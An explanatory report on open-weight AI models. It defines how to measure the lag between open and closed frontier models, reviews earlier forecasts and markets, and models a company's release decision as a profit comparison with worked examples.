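# Forecasting When Companies Will Lose the Commercial Incentive to Release Frontier AI Model Weights

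## What open weights are and who releases them

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained weights, the numbers that make it work, whatever conditions the licence sets. A model is closed if outsiders can use it only through the servers of its developer or a partner, as with the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The Chinese model families Kimi and DeepSeek are open-weight, as is most of a third, Qwen. Several companies now publish weights for models not far behind the frontier, the capability of the best publicly available model on a given date. These weights are free to download, although the models are expensive to make. According to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a forecast from the newsletter Interconnects, the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

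### Weights, training and inference

Modern AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. A weight is the strength of one connection between two units. During training, software feeds the network examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating this an enormous number of times. McGraw Hill's *Why AI's Biggest Players Want Open-Weight AI*, an article for business students, compares the weights to millions or billions of adjustable dials. The dials don't hold a list of memorised answers.

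The result is a file. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, it can be several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, but it still fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

Developers first pre-train a model by running it through huge amounts of text, images and other material. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the model for particular uses in post-training, which takes less computing power but a lot of human labour. The report puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

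Inference means running a trained model to produce answers. Each answer uses computing power, and "reasoning" models use more because they write out intermediate steps first. A developer therefore pays a very large sum to train a model before it has any customers, then a small amount for each answer. Making another copy of the weights adds almost nothing to these costs.

### Selling access and publishing weights

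Developers usually recover the cost of training a model by selling access to it. They keep the weights on servers they control, and customers send requests through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software query the model. Customers pay a subscription or a price per token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the release decision, lists other private benefits of keeping a model closed, including users' dependence, data on how people use the model, and power over the products built on it.

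Developers publish a model's weights by putting the file on a public site, usually Hugging Face. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it. Unless the licence forbids it, they can also sell access to it in competition with the developer. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models and that Nvidia paid nearly $13 billion for the site in September 2026.

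The biggest open-weight models are free to download but need more hardware than most organisations own. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the analyst firm RedMonk, describes Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, as impractical to run locally. Users of such a model mostly still pay for inference, but the developer can no longer be sure that they will buy it from the developer rather than from another provider.

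Many companies both publish a model's weights and sell access to it, sometimes selling access first and publishing the weights days or months later. Amazon sells its Ergo model through its cloud service Bedrock and also lets customers download it from Hugging Face (Millward, 2026, *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*). Alibaba does the same with Qwen3-32B. Anyone can download the weights under a permissive licence and run the model independently without paying Alibaba, while Alibaba's cloud division charges for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) and for dedicated servers. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) uses this case to distinguish a model's openness from the price of the services around it.

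### Open weights and open source

People often call these models "open source", usually incorrectly. Open-source software comes with its source code, and anyone may run, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has extended those four freedoms to AI. A release qualifies only if it includes the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

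Hardly any prominent release meets that test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that supplied the data information. Fully open models exist (a Swiss public consortium published weights, data and training code), but they come mostly from developers that are not competing commercially. Withholding the data and training code helps a company because competitors can run and adapt the finished model but don't learn how to build its successor.

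Licences are the other difference. The Open Source Initiative refused to call Meta's first LLaMA model open source because of its limits on commercial reuse (Young, 2026, *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*). A later survey of model licences, the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025*, found that about half of the models had no licence, and that custom licences, many of which restrict use, were becoming more popular. Open-source licences rely on copyright, and RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights. The label "open-weight" avoids these disputes because it requires only that the public can download the weights.

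### Why a release cannot be recalled

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes publishing weights as "one-directional". A company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot withdraw them afterwards. If Hugging Face takes a file down, that will stop casual users, but copies survive on private machines and other sites. The developer also cannot fix a flaw for every user at once, as it could with a closed model, because corrected weights help only the people who choose to install them.

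When a company stops releasing weights, its published models stay in use, and only later models are restricted to access through an interface. A company that is unsure about releasing a model also has a reason to wait, because it can publish withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones.

### Why buyers, rivals and governments want to know

Buyers have quickly come to rely on these models. According to figures Gillin cites from Vercel, a company that routes developers' requests to many different models, open-weight models handled 7% of that traffic in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten with the most traffic in August on OpenRouter, a similar service, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Routing services attract developers who shop around, so both figures probably overstate open-weight models' share of all AI use. Mozilla's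 survey of developers found that open models reach production, meaning use in a finished product, 12 percentage points less often than closed ones.

Open weights appeal to buyers partly because they offer independence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that a buyer can host the model privately and that no supplier can change it or switch it off. But this applies only to the version already downloaded. If releases stop, a business that counts on a better free model every few months would have to choose between keeping an ageing model and paying a closed supplier's prices.

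Sellers of closed models, by contrast, would benefit if open-weight releases near the frontier ended, because their models would hold their value for longer. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast AI models lose their commercial value. Over its sample, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model roughly halved. In the paper's model of the market, that change raises the share of customers who choose something other than a paid closed model from 19% to 39%, and it doubles the pressure that erodes each closed model's value. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they depend on the market model, but the direction is hard to dispute.

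Governments care mainly about misuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that once weights are public, risks spread "internationally and irreversibly". Users can also strip out the safeguards fairly easily. On AISI's tests of hacking ability, open-weight models match closed ones after four to seven months, and AISI treats this delay as time for defenders to prepare. A forecast of when companies will stop releasing weights is therefore partly a forecast of how long defenders will have. Governments can also end releases themselves. In late July 2026, the White House floated a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. By the end of the following week, 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models, according to RedMonk, and Mozilla records that Washington then declined to impose a ban.

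### The companies

Ten companies account for most of the large open-weight models on offer in December 2026.

| Company | Country | Main business | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | China | AI models | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| DeepSeek | China | AI models | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Online retail and cloud computing | Qwen 3.8-Max |
| Z.ai | China | AI models | GLM 5.3 |
| Meta | United States | Advertising on its social networks | Muse Spark Open |
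| Amazon | United States | Online retail and cloud computing | Ergo |
| Nvidia | United States | Chips and computing systems for AI | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Mistral | France | AI models and services for businesses | Mistral Large 4 |
| Reflection | United States | AI models for businesses and governments | Beam |
| Thinking Machines | United States | AI models and tools for customising them | Inkling 2 Small |

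OpenAI, Google and IBM publish weights too, but for smaller models that people can run on modest hardware.

The ten differ widely in capability. On DeepSWE, a test of programming tasks, Amazon (2026) reports scores of 77.9 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 74.2 for its own Ergo, 42.0 for Beam and 3.7 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Amazon ran these tests itself and has a model to sell, though it ranked a competitor first. Using each company's own published scores, Marshall (2026) also found, in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that neither Beam nor Muse Spark Open matched the top Chinese models on a test of command-line work.

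The third column of the table matters most for a forecast. Alibaba, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have large businesses that can cover the cost of a free model and may benefit from it. The other six have little to sell except models and the services around them. Reflection aims its model at Western companies and governments that will not or cannot use Chinese ones, as Capelouto and Gold (2026) explain in *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs*. It already has deals with several US government agencies, according to Forlini (2026) in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*.

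### The puzzle

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in late 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away," according to RedMonk. A year later, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Amazon says it did so because customers want control over their AI, which explains why customers would use the model but not how Amazon makes money from it. A more likely explanation is that Amazon makes money from what it sells alongside the model. It is previewing a version of Ergo that runs on chips Amazon designed and, by Millward's figures, is about five times as fast as Amazon's standard service.

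The general form of the puzzle is the same for all ten companies. Training costs a great deal, the product goes out free, and so the return has to come from somewhere else. There are six main candidates:

- Some people who try the free weights become customers, and pay the developer for hosting, fine-tuning or support.
- Cheap and plentiful models raise sales of complementary products, such as Nvidia's chips or Alibaba's cloud computing.
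- A licence can require a reseller fee, a payment from companies that sell access to the model.
- A strong public model gets a company noticed, and may help it to hire researchers.
- A free model pushes down the prices that rivals can charge for theirs.
- Governments may treat open developers more kindly, through lighter reporting rules or, as in China, through subsidy.

Against these stand three costs:

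- The developer loses sales to people who run the weights themselves or buy access from a cheaper host.
- The training bill comes round again with every new generation of model, and a company that gives its models away has less direct revenue to meet it.
- The developer may have to answer in law for harm done with a model that it can no longer monitor or withdraw.

Third parties currently bear much of the harm from misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* argues that where liability is weak, developers leave this harm out of their calculations, so a company may release more than is good for society. A court ruling or new statute could make developers account for it, even if the models and the market stayed the same.

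## Defining the forecast and measuring the gap to the frontier

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when companies will lose the commercial incentive to release frontier weights. Two forecasters could agree about every event of the next three years and still disagree about the answer, because one might count Amazon's Ergo as a frontier model when the other does not, or might not count a model as released if its licence requires a fee. They have to agree beforehand on how good a model must be to count as frontier, what a company must do with the weights to count as releasing them, and how many companies must stop releasing them before the incentive counts as lost.

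### How good a model must be

A fixed standard, such as the score of a named closed model, is easy to check but becomes outdated. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126, and Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot published in April 2026, scores 152. If a question used GPT-4 as its standard, the answer could stay "yes, companies still release such models" long after companies had stopped publishing anything near their best. Fixed standards suit questions about misuse better, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its rank.

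Lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability score and an open-weight model matching it. From here on, an open-weight release counts as frontier-level if its lag is at most six months, unless another limit is stated. The score required to qualify therefore rises as closed models improve.

A forecaster can also compare what a company publishes with the best model it sells. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b at 141 and GPT-5 at 150, so by this standard OpenAI was withholding the weights of its best model while publishing those of a weaker one.

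This comparison can reveal a policy change early. *Open Weight Durability* (2026), an essay by a supporter of open weights, predicts that a Chinese company whose models overtook Claude or GPT would not publish them. It adds that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped releasing them when it seemed to be ahead. A company that took the lead could keep its newest model closed and publish an older one that still met a six-month limit, so a forecaster who looked only at lag would see no change.

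### What a company must do with the weights

Licences make a release harder to define. RedMonk (2026) tracks 96 models, 51% of them open in some way, and finds that companies change their terms from one version to the next. Moonshot attached a more restrictive licence to Kimi K3 than to K2, while Alibaba made its terms less restrictive.

The main forecast works better if it counts every model with downloadable weights, including those with reseller fees. Buyers, rivals and governments care most about whether the weights are public, and a company that collects reseller fees has a reason to keep publishing. If only models without these fees counted, release would count as having stopped on the day a company added one, although anyone could still download the file. The wider definition misses a company's move from giving a model away to charging for it, so fees are better forecast in a separate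 question.

A promise to release weights should not count as a release. Mozilla puts models with weights "promised, not shipped" in a separate category. In early September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark was still closed, although Meta had said it would open the model. Meta has since published Muse Spark Open. A forecaster who had counted the promise as a release would have recorded the wrong date, without knowing whether a release would follow.

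### Who must stop, and why

"Companies will stop" could mean that one company stops or that all of them do, and the two events have very different probabilities. If five companies each had an independent 20% chance of stopping in a given year, the chance that at least one stops would be 67%, and the chance that all five stop would be 0.03%. A forecast that doesn't specify "one" or "all" could therefore be wrong by a factor of about 2,000. These numbers are invented, and real companies watch one another, so their decisions would tend to coincide, which would narrow the gap.

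A state or charity can also fund a model after the commercial reasons for making it have gone. The forecast should exclude such models because it concerns companies that expect a return. *Open Weight Durability* argues that open-weight releases almost certainly don't pay for themselves at any company today. It attributes them to overinvestment in AI, the lead held by OpenAI and Anthropic, the prestige of open development, and lax regulation. If a commercial incentive exists only when a release pays for itself, then on this account the incentive has already gone and there is nothing left to forecast.

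A broader definition of "commercial" is more useful. A company's reason for releasing weights is commercial if it expects the release to earn it more money eventually, whether by selling chips, hiring better researchers or weakening a rival. Investors' money counts as commercial, even when the investors are mistaken, because they want a profit, but grants and gifts do not count. Companies rarely disclose who paid for a training run, so the rule has to rely on public information. It can exclude models from public bodies and charities, and models whose developers have said that public or donated money covered most of the training, but it will miss some undisclosed subsidies.

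If a government bans the publication of model weights, releases stop, but a company's commercial incentive to release them may be as strong as before. A forecaster can therefore end the company's record on the day the ban takes effect, without counting the ban as a loss of incentive. Medical researchers do the same when a patient moves abroad during a trial. They keep the data up to that day and don't record a death.

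Laws that only make release more expensive, such as those that make developers pay for harm, belong in the forecast because they affect the decision to release through profits. A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, like the one the White House floated in July 2026, would belong for the same reason. Moonshot could still publish its weights under such a ban, but it would have fewer potential customers.

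Companies may also hold back a model because they think it is too dangerous. Outsiders can't easily tell this motive from a commercial one, since citing safety makes a company look better. It is simplest to count the decision as a stop either way and consider the motive afterwards.

### Counting the days

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured lag with scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The tests behind its main index change from version to version, so Raschka used its Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. The method has three steps:

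1. Note the open-weight model's score and the day its weights became public.
2. Look back for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score.
3. Count the days between the two dates.

Let *R* be the day an open-weight model was released, *s* its score, and *C(s)* the first day on which a public closed model scored at least *s*. The lag at release is *R* − *C(s)*. On any later day *t*, the lag is *t* − *C(s)*, until a higher-scoring open-weight model is released.

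Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the lag had grown to 93 days by 3 December. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which scores 323, on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached that score. Ergo is therefore about a week inside the limit for a frontier-level release, and would miss a five-month limit. Raschka gives lags at release of 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

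Figures taken on release day always understate the average lag, because it grows by a day every day until the next release. If a developer publishes a model every 90 days, and each is 64 days behind the frontier on release, the lag grows from 64 days to 154 before the next model appears and averages 109 days.

A lag in days also does not measure the difference in ability. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. In an earlier calculation, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months before but was nine points behind the best closed model of the day.

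How long open-weight models will take to reach 368 is a separate question. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is the age of the closed models that today's best open-weight model can match. The forward-looking gap is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed one. Forecasters mostly want the forward-looking gap, but only the backward-looking gap can be measured today.

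### Why estimates range from two months to ten

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The significance test is generous to open-weight models. Epoch re-estimated all the scores on many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When Epoch required a strictly higher score instead, the average lag rose to six months. Raschka's rule is similarly strict, except that it accepts a tie, so six months is the fairer comparison.

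The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), reported a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. CAISI borrowed a method from the marking of school examinations. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

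A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results. CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed level with GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model appeared to match closed models that were only two months old.

Most of that difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, close to the 96% to 100% scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On two tests whose questions are not public, it scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79% in abstract reasoning, and 44% against 78% in rewriting programs in another language. CAISI committed to its list of tests beforehand, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

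The same pattern holds across many models. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The most likely reason is that open-weight developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public tests.

Other biases can make the gap look larger than it is. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one private mathematics test, which may have raised its models' scores. But hosting can't explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores as a check. The lag measured by private tests is probably closer to what a business would notice in daily work.

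The measured gap also depends on the subject tested. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, puts the lag at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI found in July that the lag on hacking had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months in 2025. It also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump that two closed models had made in April.

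Early results for Kimi K3 justified the warning. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. The two institutes did not give the lag in months. Their overall score for Kimi K3's hacking ability had a wide margin of error because it came from a single set of 41 tasks.

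In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated that model, published in June, as similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The lag was therefore six months, down from eight, but not all of the drop reflects progress, because the July tests left out abstract reasoning, one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest subjects in May.

The table shows how far the lag of a single model depends on who tests it and how.

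| Source of scores | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | About 2 months | 2 months at most (programming only) |
| Artificial Analysis, as yaroslavvb calculates it | – | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on networks | More than 7 months | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, all subjects (CAISI in May, CAISI in July) | About 8 months | About 6 months |

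If a frontier-level release can trail the frontier by at most six months, DeepSeek V4 Pro qualifies by DeepSeek's own figures but not by CAISI's. Forecasters can't resolve the question for such a model unless they specify the test in advance.

### Models that the public has not seen

All these counts start when a closed model is released, not when its developer finished it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also estimate that if Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 114 days later. Some of the strongest models are never released to the public, and Epoch AI notes that closed developers hold models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

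Counting private models could only move the start of a lag earlier, so for any given set of scores, the published lag is a lower bound on the gap between the best model in existence and the best one anyone can download. Adding 114 days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag would nearly triple it, but that would exaggerate the gap between the companies, because Moonshot also spends time preparing finished models for release. A forecast has to measure against the public frontier, since nobody outside a company can check which models it has in private.

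### Earlier forecasts

Several people have already tried to forecast the gap, but none of them asked directly whether companies would choose to publish model weights. A widening gap could mean either that developers had closed their models or that they had fallen behind. These attempts are still useful for testing how to word a forecasting question.

*Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked this question for several successive years on the forecasting site Metaculus and drew 126 forecasters. Metaculus resolved 2024 as "no" and 2025 as "yes", then annulled 2026. Forecasting sites annul a question when they can't settle it fairly, so predictions for 2026 were not scored. The "yes" for 2025 must have relied on a looser meaning of "frontier" than "best", because no open-weight model had held first place outright on a broad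 index by mid-2026, according to FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026).

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a much stricter standard. It gives a 13% probability that an open-weight model will lead a major index on at least a quarter of the days in 2027. A tie counts as half a day, so 60 tied days count as 30 of the 91 required. FutureSearch puts the chance of an open-weight model reaching first place even briefly at 35–45%. The two estimates imply that a model that reached first place would have about a one-in-three chance of holding it for enough days. That looks a little generous, because the typical leader keeps its place for only about seven weeks, though a company could reach the total over several spells. The rules are clear, but the standard is far too high for a forecast about release, because companies could publish excellent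 weights throughout 2027 without leading any index.

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* is a prediction market with a rule close to Raschka's. It takes the release date of the best open-weight model and subtracts the date of the first closed model that matched it. Traders in the 2027 market expect a delay of 9.3 months, with the probabilities spread as follows:

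| Delay in 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 0 months | 82% |
| More than 2 months | 72% |
| More than 6 months | 50% |
| More than 12 months | 26% |
| More than 24 months | 6% |
| More than 48 months | 2% |

Taken literally, these figures give the best open-weight model of 2027 about a 50% chance of counting as frontier-level. But they are based on only a few hundred units of play money, and Manifold gives every new user 1,000, so a single newcomer could change them substantially.

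The wording also has a weakness, because it calls for "a diverse range of benchmarks" without naming any. Every figure in the comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro above could therefore qualify. The market's background note puts Llama 3 405B about two years behind GPT-4, but Raschka puts the same model 71 days behind at release, because its score matched that of a much newer closed model.

In June 2026, Dborin (2026) plotted how far open models lagged behind the frontier on Artificial Analysis's main index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not believe this forecast. When the same calculation was applied to 18 separate tests, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Programming accounted for much of the improvement,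 with its lag falling from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most other tests had grown.

Raschka published on the day the line reached zero, when the lag was actually 93 days. That is shorter than Dborin's broader average of five months.

Straight lines forecast the gap poorly, partly because it seems to move in cycles. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer jumps ahead with a new method, and then others work out how it was done. A forecaster who fits a line to the period when the gap is shrinking will predict parity just before the next jump. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match the closed model that began the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era. Three eras are too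 few to establish such a rule, and *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since.

### Three questions with rules

The following questions avoid most of these faults. They all use the Progress Index, Raschka's way of counting, and a limit of 183 days at release.

1. *Will twelve months in a row pass without a frontier-level release by any company, ending no later than 31 December 2028?* Any public download counts, under any licence. Models from public bodies and charities, or paid for mainly by them, do not. The latest qualifying release in Raschka's list is Ergo, on 1 December 2026, so the earliest possible "yes" is 1 December 2027.

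2. *Will Moonshot go twelve months without a frontier-level release while selling access to a model that would have qualified?* The clock starts on 4 November 2026 and restarts with each qualifying release, and the deadline is again the end of 2028. If Moonshot has no model good enough to qualify, it has fallen behind and the answer is "no". Any other company's name can replace Moonshot's.

3. *On 31 December 2027, will the licence of the highest-scoring open-weight model require a reseller fee?* The licence that accompanies the weights on that day decides the answer. A fee that applies only to large resellers still counts.

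The question about all companies matters most to buyers and to people who defend computer systems, but a "yes" could have several causes. Developers might keep their best models closed, or they might stop training them because free models bring in too little money. Both would be commercial failures. Developers might also try as hard as ever and fail to keep pace. The question about Moonshot isolates a decision to withhold weights. Asking it about every company that now publishes frontier-level weights helps to estimate the closing rate, which is the yearly probability that such a company stops publishing them.

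The twelve-month wait allows for companies that sell access to a model before releasing its weights. UK AISI and CAISI record that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. Without the wait, a forecaster could have classified the model as closed between those dates.

If a law forbids a company to publish model weights, its record ends that day. If laws stop every qualifying company, the question about all companies is void. A model counts only if Artificial Analysis scores it within 60 days of its release. If Artificial Analysis abandons the Progress Index, Epoch's index replaces it, using the strict comparison of scores, not the generous one.

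Anyone who distrusts public tests can ask the same questions using private ones. The limit should then rise from six months to about ten, because private tests show nearly twice the lag. With a six-month limit, some models would fail because the test changed, even if companies published the same models.

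## The release decision as a comparison of profits

Once a company has trained a model, it can keep the weights private and sell access, or publish them and compete with everyone else who sells access to the model. A company that cares only about profit will publish when that earns more than keeping the model closed. Writing this comparison as an inequality shows which quantities a forecaster has to estimate. Economists have begun to study the decision, and disagree about whether the incentive to publish shrinks as models get better.

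### The inequality

The sales a company risks by publishing its new model's weights depend on the model's lead over the best open-weight model already available. This lead can be measured as the number of months until another company publishes weights as good. Until then, anyone who wants that level of ability has to pay the developer or another closed supplier. Afterwards, customers can get an equivalent from cheap hosts whatever the developer does, so keeping its own weights private protects very little revenue.

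A company that cares only about profit publishes if

*G* > (1 − *s*) × *m* × *L* + *D*

where

- *m* is what the model would earn each month if it stayed closed, after the cost of inference;
- *s* is the share of those earnings that the company would keep if it published the weights;
- *L* is the lead in months;
- *G* is every other gain from openness, such as extra sales of complementary products, easier hiring or weaker rivals;
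- *D* is the extra liability that the company expects, meaning the probability of having to pay for harm multiplied by the amount.

The comparison depends only on differences between the two choices. A closed model can also impress recruits or cause harm, so *G* and *D* include only the effects that publication adds.

Lost sales are the product of three numbers, so a company with no lead loses no sales by publishing, however much it sells. Amazon's Ergo comes close to this case. When Amazon published it, anyone could already download the higher-scoring Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Amazon had no lead with customers willing to use a Chinese model. It had a real lead with customers who won't use one, because their nearest free alternative was something like Reflection's much weaker Beam, so publishing probably did lose Amazon some sales.

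Monthly earnings also differ between companies for reasons that have little to do with model quality. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) contrasts OpenAI, whose business goal is to have the leading model, with Meta, which uses models to support its other businesses. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive as saying in 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". For such a company, *m* is close to zero, and publishing costs little however large its lead. If the company later builds a paid service, the cost of publishing rises even if its models and its rivals stay the same.

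A company's lead over the best open-weight model also depends on what other companies publish. If the developer of that model stops publishing, every other developer's lead grows, and each would lose more sales by publishing its own weights. One withdrawal can therefore cause others. But as long as one strong developer keeps publishing, the rest would lose few sales by doing the same.

### A worked example

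As an invented example, suppose a closed model would earn $40 million a month during its lead. If the company publishes the weights, it keeps 40% of that, or $16 million, because the other customers run the model themselves or move to a cheaper host. Publishing the weights therefore costs the company $24 million a month. Suppose also that it brings $300 million in other gains and that expected liability is zero.

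The company breaks even when its lost sales add up to $300 million, which takes 300 / 24 = 12.5 months. It should publish if its lead is shorter than that. In symbols, the break-even lead is (*G* − *D*) / ((1 − *s*) × *m*).

| Case | Monthly earnings if closed | Share kept if open | Monthly loss from openness | Break-even lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $40m | 40% | $24m | 12.5 months |
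| Sales ten times larger | $400m | 40% | $240m | 1.25 months |
| Reseller fees added | $40m | 70% | $12m | 25 months |

If sales grow tenfold, publishing is profitable only when the company's lead is under about five weeks. Growth alone could therefore remove its incentive to publish, even if its attitude to openness doesn't change. This assumes that the other gains stay at $300 million. If they come from selling chips or cloud computing to the same customers, they may grow tenfold too, which would keep the break-even lead at 12.5 months. So a forecaster needs to know whether a company's sales of access are growing faster than the businesses that benefit from a free model.

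Reseller fees work in the other direction. They recover some of what the company loses to rival hosts, and the break-even lead doubles.

With a lead of 10 months, the closed model in the starting case earns $400 million. The open one earns $160 million from access and $300 million in other gains, for a total of $460 million. Releasing the weights is therefore more profitable, but by a thin margin of $60 million. A 2% chance of a $3 billion court award against the company would cancel that margin, because its expected cost is also $60 million.

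Timing could also reverse the result. Income from selling access arrives at once, whereas better recruits or a larger market for chips may take years to bring in money. If the $300 million arrives after two years, and the company discounts future money at 30% a year, that sum is worth about $178 million today. The break-even lead then falls to 7.4 months, so the company should keep this model closed.

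### Training costs come before the decision

Training costs don't explain a company's decision to release or withhold a model's weights, because by then it has already spent the money, whichever option it chooses. MIT Sloan gives the usual explanation for closed models, which is that training is expensive and some companies keep their models proprietary to defray the cost. It adds that high markups are almost inevitable when there are few sellers. This is a reasonable account of why anyone pays to train a frontier model in the first place.

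Suppose training the model in the example cost $500 million. After subtracting that cost, the company loses $100 million if it keeps the weights closed and $40 million if it releases them. It would regret having trained the model, but it should still release the weights.

Before training starts, the company can still avoid the cost of training. If it expects to earn $460 million from an open model and $400 million from a closed one, it won't train either for $500 million. If training costs $430 million, the open version would make $30 million and the closed version would lose $30 million, so the company trains the model only because it can release the weights. A high training cost rules out any project that earns too little, open or closed, so it does not in itself favour closed models.

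A buyer waiting for the next free model can't tell whether companies are withholding good models or have stopped training them, but the warning signs differ. Companies are more likely to withhold models as their sales of access grow and their leads over competitors lengthen. They are more likely to stop training if the bills outgrow their budgets and fundraising.

In practice, the decisions to train a model and to release its weights aren't completely separate. A company that has nearly run out of cash needs income quickly to pay for its next model, so it will discount slow gains more heavily. Past training costs can therefore push it towards keeping its weights closed, even though the inequality doesn't include those costs.

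### Waiting before publishing

The inequality treats release as a choice between now and never, but a company can also sell access first and publish the weights later. In the example, each month of waiting earns the company an extra $24 million, but the other gains shrink as the model ages.

The company should publish at once if those gains shrink by $30 million a month, but wait until its lead runs out if they shrink by only $10 million a month. In the second case, waiting would bring in $400 million from closed sales and leave $200 million in other gains, for a total of $600 million, compared with $460 million from immediate release.

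A weakening incentive may therefore show up first as a longer release delay, the time between a model's launch as a service and the publication of its weights. A company could keep publishing the weights of every model it makes, but too late for them to count as frontier-level.

Competition limits how long a company can wait. Of the benefits of release, publicity probably fades fastest, since few people will notice a free model once another company has published one as good. A developer that expects a rival's release next month has a reason to publish before then.

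### Leads, company size and complementary services

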